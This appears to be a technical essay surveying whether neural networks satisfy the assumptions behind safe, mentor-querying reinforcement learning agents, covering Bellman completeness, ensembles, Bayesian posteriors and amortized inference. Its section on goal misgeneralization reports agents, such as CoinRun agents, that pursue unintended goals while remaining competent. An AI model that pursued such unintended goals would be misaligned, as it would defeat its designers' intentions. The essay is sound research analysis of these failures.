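The difficulty comes from over-coverage, meaning that the data include states the agent can never reach. A second theorem covers data collected by running actual policies. The number of records must then grow either as a power of S, or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or with how far ahead the agent plans. The problem disappears if every action has a fixed outcome, because a single record is then enough to show what an action does.

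In this example, the value function is realizable, which is a weaker condition than having the true environment in a class of world-models. A learner with world-models would need a separate model for every possible hidden set of rooms, and even the logarithm of the number of models grows with the number of rooms. This matters for neural agents because many of them learn values directly. An agent like Golden Handcuffs, which defers when its predicted value falls too low, would use those values to decide when to call the porter.

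### Completeness and why a larger class can lose it

The standard way to rule out such cases is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the class also contains each function's *backup*, the values obtained by working back one step. A small example shows what goes wrong without it. The robot moves from place 1 to place 2 and then stays there. There are no rewards, so the true value of both places is 0. The learner has one adjustable number, θ, and estimates the values as θ and 2θ, so the class contains the true values at θ = 0.

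A common method, *fitted Q*, repeatedly backs up its current estimates and fits a function from the class to the result. With a discount factor of 0.95, both backed-up values are 0.95 × 2θ = 1.9θ. No choice of θ gives both places the same nonzero value, so the method uses the closest fit. With equal data from both places, that fit multiplies θ by 1.14 each round, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 700 after 50 rounds. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can happen even with unlimited data, exact fitting and the true value function in the class.

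If the class contained only the true function, it would be complete, since backing up zeros gives zeros. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 makes it incomplete, because that function's backup, with values 1.9 and 1.9, is not in the class. Adding functions can't break realizability, because the true function stays in the class.

In the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, the learning theorist Gene Li considers realizability perhaps reasonable in practice, because huge networks conceivably have a small misspecification error and so are "approximately realizable". But Li finds completeness seriously at odds with practice, where nobody expects adding one function to the class to break an algorithm, "never mind massively overparameterizing everything".

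The class of all functions is complete because it contains every backup, so a network large enough to represent every function would meet the condition. But, like the robot that considered every possible floor map, a learner with that class can't generalize unless it favors some functions over others. The class of functions that a network of intermediate size can represent isn't guaranteed to be complete.

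Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number, β (unrelated to the pessimistic agent's cutoff). The difference between a function and its backup is its *Bellman error*. For each function, Zanette measures how far its backup is from the nearest function in the class, as a fraction of the Bellman error. The largest such fraction is β, which is 0 for a complete class and at most 1. For a finite class F and n records, the error in the predicted value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

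1/(1 − γ) · 1/(1 − β) · √(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n),

where γ is the discount factor. Earlier bounds had an error term that remained however many records the learner had. In Zanette's bound, incompleteness only makes learning slower. At β = 0.7, the bound is about three times larger than for a complete class, which about eleven times as much data would offset.

So realizability and coverage are enough if β is below 1 and the learning method converges. In the two-place example, β is about 0.94, so the bound is 16 times larger and a learner would need about 260 times as much data. The bound applies to a method that minimizes a corrected Bellman error, and that method finds θ = 0. It applies to fitted Q only when fitted Q converges, which it doesn't do here. In the hard cases that Foster and colleagues constructed, β approaches 1.

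For an agent that must act safely, completeness may still not be enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, study the more realistic case in which the data cover the best policy but not every other one. They assume realizability and completeness, with only four candidate value functions. The best first action pays slightly more than the alternative, by an amount Δ, and the two lead to different groups of rooms. To come within ε of the best policy, the learner still needs at least on the order of

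(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

records. With ε and Δ both at 0.01 and a very large number of rooms, that is about a million, leaving out constants. A learner can narrow the value function down to a few candidates and still be unable to tell which policy is safe to deploy. Their positive results need a further assumption, for example that the best action is clearly better than the rest.

### Untried actions and the prior

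Bayesian agents have a similar gap in their knowledge, even when the true environment is among those they consider. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

They show how completely the prior can determine what the agent believes about untried actions. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that includes every computable environment but gives most of the weight to one. This environment produces the same observations as the agent's ordinary mixture of models as long as the agent follows the policy, and zero reward forever after any deviation. Nothing the agent observes while following the policy can change this environment's share of the weight. If that share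 is about 99%, deviating has a predicted value below 0.01, so the agent follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Realizability holds because the true environment has positive weight throughout.

Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies work in the same way, which is useful there because it keeps the agent from trying something new. But if a prior predicted high rewards for deviating, evidence couldn't correct it either until the agent deviated. Realizability doesn't determine which kind of prior a trained network resembles.

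The mentor extends what the agent can learn. Cohen and Hutter prove that all the models in the pessimistic agent's top set eventually make nearly correct predictions about what will happen if the agent follows its own policy. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a Bayesian agent whose mentor sometimes acts comes to predict correctly what will happen under the mentor's policy as well as its own. If the mentor is a porter who never takes the stairs, the robot gets no data on what happens there. This is harmless only as long as the robot's untested beliefs about the stairs keep it away from them.

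A learned predictor can lead an agent to choose the worse action even when it is right about everything in its training data. In one of Suwandi's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and another action gives the same reward with probability 0.9. The training data contain only the safe action. The predictor is exactly right about that action but predicts a probability of 0.1 for the other, so the agent chooses the safe action and gets 0.4 less reward on average than it could have. If the other action's true probability were 0.1 and the predictor gave it 0.9, the agent would choose that action and again get 0.4 less on average. The training loss is zero in both cases.

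Suwandi also bounds the error in a policy's predicted value when coverage is incomplete. Let η be the predictor's excess training loss per episode, in bits, compared with the ideal Bayesian mixture. Call a history and action poorly covered if the policy produces them more than c times as often as the data do. If values lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most

(probability of reaching a poorly covered history) + √(0.35 · c · η).

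With η = 0.0001 and c = 100, the square root is about 0.06. If a policy enters the corridor in every episode and none of the data come from there, the first term is 1, and reducing the training loss can't help. Planning makes this worse because it selects the policy with the highest predicted value, and so tends to favor places where the predictions are too high.

Training data can be especially scarce when a rare environment coincides with a rare action. Suppose a network trains on many simulated buildings, as in Kosoy's proposal. One building in 1,000 has a staircase that the robot can recognize from the entrance, and the data-collecting robot enters the corridor in one episode in 100. Only one episode in 100,000 then shows what happens at the stairs, so a large error there barely affects the average loss. Suwandi proves that this multiplication of the two frequencies is unavoidable in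 general, even for a prior that covers every computable environment.

### A preference for simple functions

Much of the evidence suggests that gradient descent favours simple functions among the 2¹²⁴ that fit the porter's answers, partly because most parameter settings compute simple functions.

The smallest network is a single unit that outputs "stop" when a weighted sum of the ten features is above 0, and "go" otherwise. Suppose its weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. It outputs "go" in all 1,024 situations exactly when none of the ten weights is positive, which has probability 1 in 1,024. If every function of ten features were equally likely, the probability of "always go" would be about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹.

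In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a similar bias in deep networks. They studied functions of seven yes-or-no features, of which there are 2¹²⁸, and estimated how often a network with random parameters computes each one. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the functions became more complex, fast enough to offset the exponential growth in the number of functions. Using these probabilities as a Bayesian prior, they predicted quite accurately which functions gradient descent would find.

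They could weaken the bias without changing which functions the network could represent. When the random initial weights are large enough, deep networks of a certain kind enter a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to the input produce very different outputs. In the extreme case, every function becomes equally likely. A learner with that prior could fit the porter's 900 answers perfectly but would still be guessing about the other 124.

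Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove a related result in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They assume a small "teacher" network produced the labels and consider a larger network with random parameters. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is 0, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. A function that needs few units therefore corresponds to a large share of the parameter settings.

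Suppose about 1,000 parameters have to be right for the large network to match the teacher, and each has 16 possible values. A random network then matches with a probability of at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, however many other parameters it has. A learner that draws random networks until one fits all the training examples will draw at most around 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ before it reaches one that matches the teacher. For an error rate of at most 1% on new examples, with 99% confidence, it needs roughly ln(2⁴⁰⁰⁰)/0.01 training examples, or about 280,000, almost regardless of the large network's size. The learner is impractical, but the theorem helps explain why extra parameters need not hurt generalization.

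Compression results for language models also suggest that large networks have a simplicity bias. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) found that larger models compress better than smaller ones, and Qiu and colleagues later reported a similar pattern. These three works are the evidence Ebtekar and Cohen cite for the bias.

This is the best available evidence that the truth gets a reasonable prior weight, since real buildings and porters follow many simple regularities. But the theorem about teacher networks assumes realizability, and its guarantee applies only to new examples from the training distribution. A preference for simplicity also doesn't always favour caution. For example, if the porter answered "go" in all 900 labelled situations, the simplest function that fits is "always go".

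A Bayesian learner with the same preference would keep some doubt. Suppose its prior halves a function's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, and naming a single exception takes ten bits. Each function with one exception then has 1/1,024 of the weight of "always go". If we ignore functions with more exceptions, the 124 one-exception functions that fit the porter's answers together have about 11% of the posterior. A trained network computes only one function, probably "always go", so the 11% is lost unless something else in the agent represents it.

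Mingard and colleagues separate the main question of why networks generalize at all from "2nd order effects", which they say include concerns that too strong a preference for simplicity could do harm. This distinction is fair for average accuracy, but the second-order effects could matter most for an agent that must recognize rare exceptions.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

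A preference for simple predictors often leaves several candidates. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the daily infection rate b and the average number of infectious days D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of b − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference.

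For example, b = 0.3 with D = 10 and b = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and about 12% in the second. The model class is correct and the early fit is excellent, yet the early data don't determine how high the peak will be.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports the same problem in neural networks. It compares 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs but more than 2 points on heavily pixelated ones. Classifiers for eye disease also varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Ordinary test scores did not predict which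 copies would do badly.

Training data can also leave open which goal an agent learns to pursue. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, using levels that always had a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much less common, which suggests the cause was missing data rather than a lack of capacity.

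*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases that are closer to learning from a mentor. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When it was later paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner and kept collecting penalties. The agent had learned to follow its partner, which worked as well in training as learning the order.

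In the other case, Gopher, a language model, was given example dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled one or three correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" This error was harmless because it only led to unnecessary questions. A robot trained only on records in which the porter was never needed could make the opposite error and fail to ask for help when it needs it.

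### Good predictions and world models

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well enough has to learn the laws behind its data, which it could then apply in new situations. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained over 99.99% of the variation in held-out data.

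They then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the forces on the planets. Newton's law of gravitation determines both the orbits and the forces, so a network that had learned the law should have needed few examples, but its force predictions were poor. The formulas the researchers found to describe these predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. In the board game Othello, their networks tended to treat different positions alike if these allowed the same legal next moves, which is enough to predict the next legal move but leaves out much of the board.

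This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. It's weaker evidence about what the network represents, because the test measures what the network learns most readily from a few new examples. The network might contain information about forces even if this kind of training doesn't draw on it. The transformer was also fairly small and trained only on orbits, so we can't infer from this result how well a much larger model trained on varied data would do.

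An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the robot's problem. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their predictions included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced occasional detours, transformers trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination. One trained on random walks did far better, presumably because random walks include the turns that efficient drivers avoid.

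Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can extract an estimate of the probability p of each outcome of each action. The error in the estimate is at most

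√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

One can estimate the probability an agent acts on by offering it a choice between two goals, such as making an outcome happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The estimate comes from the value of k at which the agent switches goals. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.024 for an outcome with a probability of 0.5.

The two results are compatible because Vafa and colleagues studied networks that predict the next item in a sequence, whereas the theorem is about agents that succeed at a wide range of long tasks. Richens and colleagues also prove that competence at one-step goals is not enough to reveal a world model. A robot that has made 10,000 deliveries through the hall hasn't shown the competence that the theorem assumes. To show it, the robot would have to succeed at goals throughout the building, including the corridor,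 so the problem of coverage returns.

Even an agent that satisfies the theorem could be wrong about rare disasters. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error of about 0.0015, so the extracted estimate could be 0. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a building where a robot that falls down the stairs can't get back up.

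## What neural posteriors and ensembles represent

A single trained network loses the functions with exceptions, so an agent needs a method that represents more than one function to keep them. Engineers can approximate a posterior over a network's parameters, train several networks and compare them, or train one network to generate hypotheses in proportion to their posterior weights. Each method protects a pessimistic agent only if the method's output includes the truth, the truth's disaster copy, or another hypothesis that predicts the danger.

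### Bayesian neural networks

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of a single setting. The designers choose a prior, typically a bell curve centred on zero for each parameter. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the training data to give a posterior. For a new input, the network averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Ordinary training looks for only the setting with the highest posterior density.

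Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish such a model's *support*, the range of datasets it could produce with parameters drawn from the prior, from its *inductive biases*, the relative probabilities it gives to those datasets. They recommend a large support. To fit monthly airline passenger numbers, for example, they prefer a polynomial of degree 10,000 to a straight line or a cubic, because some setting of its coefficients describes reality better than either. But they warn that a model whose support contains the truth won't converge to it efficiently if the prior spreads its probability too evenly.

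Two priors about the porter can have the same support but lead to very different predictions. The first makes all 2^1024 functions of the robot's ten features equally likely. The second gives "always go" an extra 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over all the functions. After the porter has answered "go" in ten different situations, the probability of "go" in an eleventh is still 50% under the first prior but 99.6% under the second. The second prior also gives "always go" about 10³⁰⁷ times the weight of any function with a single exception. Such a function still has positive weight, so realizability holds if it is the true one, but no practical cutoff would keep it in a top set.

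Real networks resemble the second prior more than the first. Wilson and Izmailov found that Bayesian neural networks can fit photographs with random labels but assign much higher prior probability to the correct labels.

### What near-exact sampling found

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, and approximations that use little compute may miss much of it. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which is accurate but needs far more compute. It treats the parameter setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior, and records the position at intervals. In the long run, the share of recorded positions in each region matches that region's posterior probability.

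Researchers collected 720 posterior samples for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. The result was still not quite exact. Separate runs gave similar results for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some parameters differed between runs.

On ordinary test photographs, the average over these near-exact posterior samples was more accurate than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50. The order reversed on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and under severe corruption even a single trained network did better than the average.

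*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the network receives zeros from them. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the predictions, so the data contain no information about it and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each posterior sample therefore contains random draws from the prior for these weights. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, the random weights disrupt the prediction. Ordinary training usually penalizes large weights, which shrinks the unused ones to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners.

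The same problem arises with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal. The near-exact posterior classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the model class isn't the cause, since it contains the ordinary network's solution, which is much more robust to the corruption. The posterior doesn't concentrate on that solution because the training data don't support it over the alternatives.

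For an agent that can defer, though, a wrong prediction matters less than whether the samples disagree. Suppose the robot has a drop sensor that read 0 throughout training. The network's log-odds for "go" are 3 plus the sensor reading times a weight w, which has a standard normal prior. At the stairs, the sensor reads 5. The ordinary network has w = 0, so it gives "go" a probability of 95%. But 27% of posterior samples have a w below −0.6, which makes "stop" more likely than "go". Ten samples have a 96% chance of including at least one of these, which would give a pessimistic robot a reason to query the porter.

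The robot would also query about harmless novelties, such as a scratch on the camera lens. Izmailov and colleagues improve accuracy on corrupted images with a prior that keeps weights small in directions the training data don't cover. If this reduced the standard deviation of w to 0.1, only about one sample in a billion would favour "stop" at the stairs. A prior that improves accuracy can therefore also remove the disagreement that would have triggered a query.

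The near-exact posterior was also only modestly better than an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested whether low confidence could distinguish such pictures from CIFAR-10 photographs. The posterior was less confident about a random picture from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, than about a random CIFAR-10 picture 85.7% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 88.1% and 85.3%. A specialized detector that doesn't use a posterior reached 88.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.1% on house numbers.

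Hypotheses with low posterior weight are even harder to keep. In the numerical example for Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the weight of the disaster copy could fall to 10⁻⁷. At that weight, an agent that relied on posterior samples would need about 46 million independent ones for a 99% chance of including it. At roughly 70,000 passes through the data per sample, that would take about three trillion passes.

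### Ensembles and correlated errors

Ensembles take much less compute. The members of a *deep ensemble* usually have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

Kosoy and Hubinger discussed this approach in 2021 in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Hubinger argued that if gradient descent finds something like the single most probable model, it would be very hard to get from that model to the set of top models Cohen's imitation learner needs. Kosoy thought that training from random initial conditions, or with added noise, could plausibly produce something like that set. Hubinger replied that models from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated. He added that large networks tend to vary little between training runs and will probably vary even less as they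 grow.

Suppose each of ten networks has a 20% chance of representing the staircase, and the pessimistic robot needs only one that does. The probability that all ten fail to represent it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if the networks are independent, but 80%, the same as for a single network, if they are perfectly correlated.

Partial correlation between networks can also greatly increase the chance that they all miss the staircase. Suppose each network has a 40% chance of representing any staircase in one half of the cases, but no network can represent those in the other half because the shared training data lack them. Each network's overall chance is still 20%, but all ten miss the staircase about 50% of the time. With 100 networks, the chance that all miss would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if they were independent, but with this shared gap it stays at about 50%.

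The drop sensor is a gap of this kind. A penalty on large weights shrinks w to 0 in every member, so they all predict "go" at the stairs. Without the penalty, each member would keep its random initial w, because a sensor that always reads 0 in training produces no gradient for w. The members would then disagree in much the same way as the posterior samples do. Only the ensemble trained without the penalty would call the porter, even though both have the same capacity and data.

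Independent draws do not help much if the hazard has low posterior weight. In the example with 900 "go" answers, each function with one exception has about 0.09% of the posterior. Ten independent draws from the exact posterior would include a particular exception less than 1% of the time, and it would take about 5,300 draws to have a 99% chance of including it.

### What disagreement measures

In theory, an ensemble's members should disagree most where the data don't constrain them. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance among its members and the members' average uncertainty. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If one network gives "go" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their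 average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the variance accounts for the remaining 0.32. If both networks give "go" a probability of 0.5, the total is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.

They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, using ordinary test images and images from shifted or corrupted datasets. The variance was higher on the shifted images. But among images on which the average member was equally uncertain, the variance was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary images. The members' disagreement therefore added little to what their individual uncertainty already indicated about the shift.

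Abe and colleagues also found that an ensemble and a single larger network tended to improve most over a single smaller network on the same images. These tests used new pictures of familiar categories, so we can't infer from them how an ensemble would respond to a new kind of hazard.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a similar result for a simplified network in which the hidden units are random and training adjusts only the output weights. If each ensemble member has more hidden units than there are training examples, the average prediction of infinitely many members equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide network. The variance among members is therefore their average squared distance from that network's prediction. This variance measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity,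 which may differ from how much uncertainty remains given the data.

When the hidden units' outputs follow a normal distribution, the variance for a new input is

r² · ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units, N is the number of training examples and ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the function the infinitely wide network learns. The factor r² is the uncertainty that remains in a *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian model with a prior directly over functions. With six training examples, increasing D from 200 to 20,000 makes the variance about 100 times smaller, although r² stays the same. A robot that queried the porter whenever the variance passed a fixed threshold would query less often with wider networks, even though it knew no more about the building.

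In this special case, designers could correct for width by rescaling the threshold. With ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the relationship between the variance and the Gaussian process uncertainty could vary substantially from one input to another, so no single rescaling would work. In their experiments on housing prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks also behaved much like one larger network, though the match was less exact. The theory doesn't cover networks whose hidden units change during training, but it supports Hubinger's expectation that larger networks will disagree less.

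Kosoy had also suggested looking for disagreement directly, rather than relying on a random ensemble member to disagree. For each prediction, engineers could train a second network to predict the opposite and compare the two networks' training times or the sizes of their weights. But an overparameterized network can probably fit the training data along with almost any opposite prediction, so the comparison would have to distinguish a plausible staircase from an arbitrary exception. Kosoy offered this as one of several ideas and described them as nowhere near a solution.

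### Gradient descent as a posterior sampler

Kosoy's ensemble proposal works best if separate training runs find functions in proportion to their posterior weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and for several variants. In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a yes-or-no classification task until each fitted all the training data. They counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a test set and compared this with an estimate of the pattern's posterior probability, which is how often it would appear among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data.

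The two sets of probabilities agreed well across several architectures and datasets. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both distributions.

So there is good evidence that SGD finds common functions about as often as a posterior sampler would, but the evidence is much weaker for rare functions. A million training runs would usually miss a function with a probability of one in a hundred million, and disaster copies can be far rarer than that. The experiments also identified functions only by their outputs on a test set of ordinary examples, so two networks counted as the same function could still give different outputs about the stairs.

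*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes conditions under which SGD should approximate a posterior. The steps must be small, each batch must be a tiny part of the data, and the gradient noise must change slowly across parameter space. The parameters then follow a random motion whose long-run distribution is a tempered posterior. Its temperature rises with the step size and falls with the batch size. Gradient descent on the full dataset has a temperature of zero, so it only optimizes the fit.

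A temperature of T raises posterior weights to the power 1/T. If this applied directly to a list of functions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce an exception's weight relative to "always go" from 1/1,024 to about a millionth. SafeBayes has the opposite effect.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) also found experimentally that SGD put more probability on one cluster of solutions than an approximate posterior did. The two distributions nearly matched only after the SGD distribution was tempered.

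*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) considers it unlikely that training real networks amounts to sampling from the posterior. SGD with suitable added noise would sample from it in principle, but would take unrealistically long. Ordinary SGD also has the wrong distribution at small scales. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyses a case in which SGD ends up on a one-dimensional subset of parameter space, while the posterior gives positive probability to every region, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite.

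These objections are about parameters, whereas Mingard and colleagues compared functions. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so SGD could find the right functions in roughly the right proportions while visiting only a small part of parameter space. But the regions it misses may contain additional functions, such as one with a staircase. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues compared ensembles with their near-exact posterior and found that the ensembles' predictions were noticeably different, though closer than those of a standard approximation that needs little compute.

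### Networks that generate hypotheses

*Amortized inference* trains a network in advance to approximate the results of Bayes' rule, so that each later inference takes little compute. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes it central to Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals and is intended partly as a guardrail for other agents. One network would generate explicit theories about the world in proportion to their posterior weights, so the posterior would be over theories instead of network parameters. Another would answer questions, such as how likely an action is to cause harm, by approximating the average answer over those theories.

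We can train such a generator without calculating the whole posterior. For each theory, the system multiplies the prior weight by the probability the theory gives to the data, and the generator learns to produce theories in proportion to these products. In the three-map example, the products after the handrail came into view were 0.06, 0.03 and 0.08, so a perfectly trained generator would produce map A twice as often as map B, and map C most often. Bengio and colleagues explain that the training loss is zero only when the generator matches the posterior. More computation can therefore bring the generator closer to the posterior without more real-world data.

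But this holds only if training checks every theory. Suppose a generator produces map A two thirds of the time and map B one third, and has never produced map C. The ratio between A and B is correct, so checking only those two maps reveals no error, and the robot still falls down the stairs, as it did when map C was missing from the class.

Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They acknowledge that considering every valid theory would be computationally infeasible, and suggest giving the system all existing human theories as a partial remedy. That remedy would work for map C if the porter could draw it. It would help less with disasters nobody has thought of, which Cohen and Hutter's disaster copies cover automatically.

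Limited computation can also reduce the weight of a true theory. In practice, Scientist AI might use a neural network to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and the network would tend to underestimate the fit of theories that require a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues consider this an advantage because it would lead the system to use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But the martingale guarantee for the true model's weight assumes exact probabilities, so it doesn't cover a true theory that loses weight this way.

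They also caution that researchers have tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than frontier models to generate. How to scale the methods up is an open question.

The training loss affects which hypotheses an approximate posterior keeps. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher et al., 2025) compares two losses for training networks that read a dataset and output an approximate posterior over the parameters of a statistical model. The *forward* KL divergence averages the mismatch between the true and approximate posteriors over the true one, and the *reverse* divergence averages it over the approximate one. If the network gives zero weight to a hypothesis that has a weight of 0.001 in the true posterior and rescales the others, the forward divergence is infinite, but the reverse divergence is only about 0.001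 nats.

The reverse loss generally gave better predictions. On one nonlinear regression task, a transformer had a prediction loss of 0.39 when trained with the reverse loss and 16.1 when trained with the forward loss. A likely reason is that a limited approximation that covers every peak of the posterior also covers the poor hypotheses between them. Designers who chose the loss by predictive accuracy would therefore often choose the reverse loss, which barely penalizes leaving out a rare hazard.

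Amortized inference also depends on its training tasks. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) states that amortized inference becomes less accurate and less stable when the data come from a different process than the training data. Kosoy's proposal to train a network on artificial environments has the same limitation.

Shreshtth and colleagues use large language models to illustrate amortization, because one training run that takes a great deal of computation lets every later use take little. Mittal and colleagues draw a closer connection, in which a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt can be viewed as approximating the average prediction over the hypotheses that might explain those examples.

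Even if that approximation were perfect, a pessimistic agent would need more than an average. An average 1% probability of harm could mean that every hypothesis gives harm a 1% chance, or that a single hypothesis with 1% of the weight predicts certain harm and the rest predict none. With a sufficiently cautious cutoff, the agent would refuse to act in the second case but might act in the first, and it cannot distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

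## Guarantees that replace the assumption with another

Since the true model may not be among a neural agent's hypotheses, some researchers look for guarantees that don't require it to be. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell replace the realizability assumption with assumptions about the agent's mentor. Vanessa Kosoy instead uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. A large network doesn't automatically meet the conditions of either approach.

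### Advice that carries over to similar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, each situation x is a point in n-dimensional space. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or queries a mentor who follows a fixed policy π. Action a avoids a catastrophe in situation x with probability μ(x, a), which the agent never observes. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

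*Local generalization* is the assumption that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from doing in x what the mentor would do in x′. For example, if a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably safe too. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distances.

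This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose a robot visits random points in a corridor of length 1 a million times. L = 1, and the robot queries the mentor at most 10,000 times. The corridor has 100,000 sections, and in each one a coin flip decided which of two actions is right. The wrong action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 200,000 in the middle, which local generalization allows. At least 90% of the sections never contain a query. The robot can only guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps and has roughly a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor never causes one. In a similar corridor with more sections, that chance falls to about 2% with a billion steps and a million queries.

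Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent whose query rate goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in some environment. This follows from a lower bound on regret, which is the total, over all steps, of how much more likely the agent's actions are to cause a catastrophe than the mentor's. If the agent makes Q queries on average in the worst case, its worst-case regret is at least on the order of L · √(T/(Q + 1)).

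The corridor is difficult because the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The positive result excludes this by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also *smooth*, meaning that the probability of any region is at most 1/σ times its share of the whole space.

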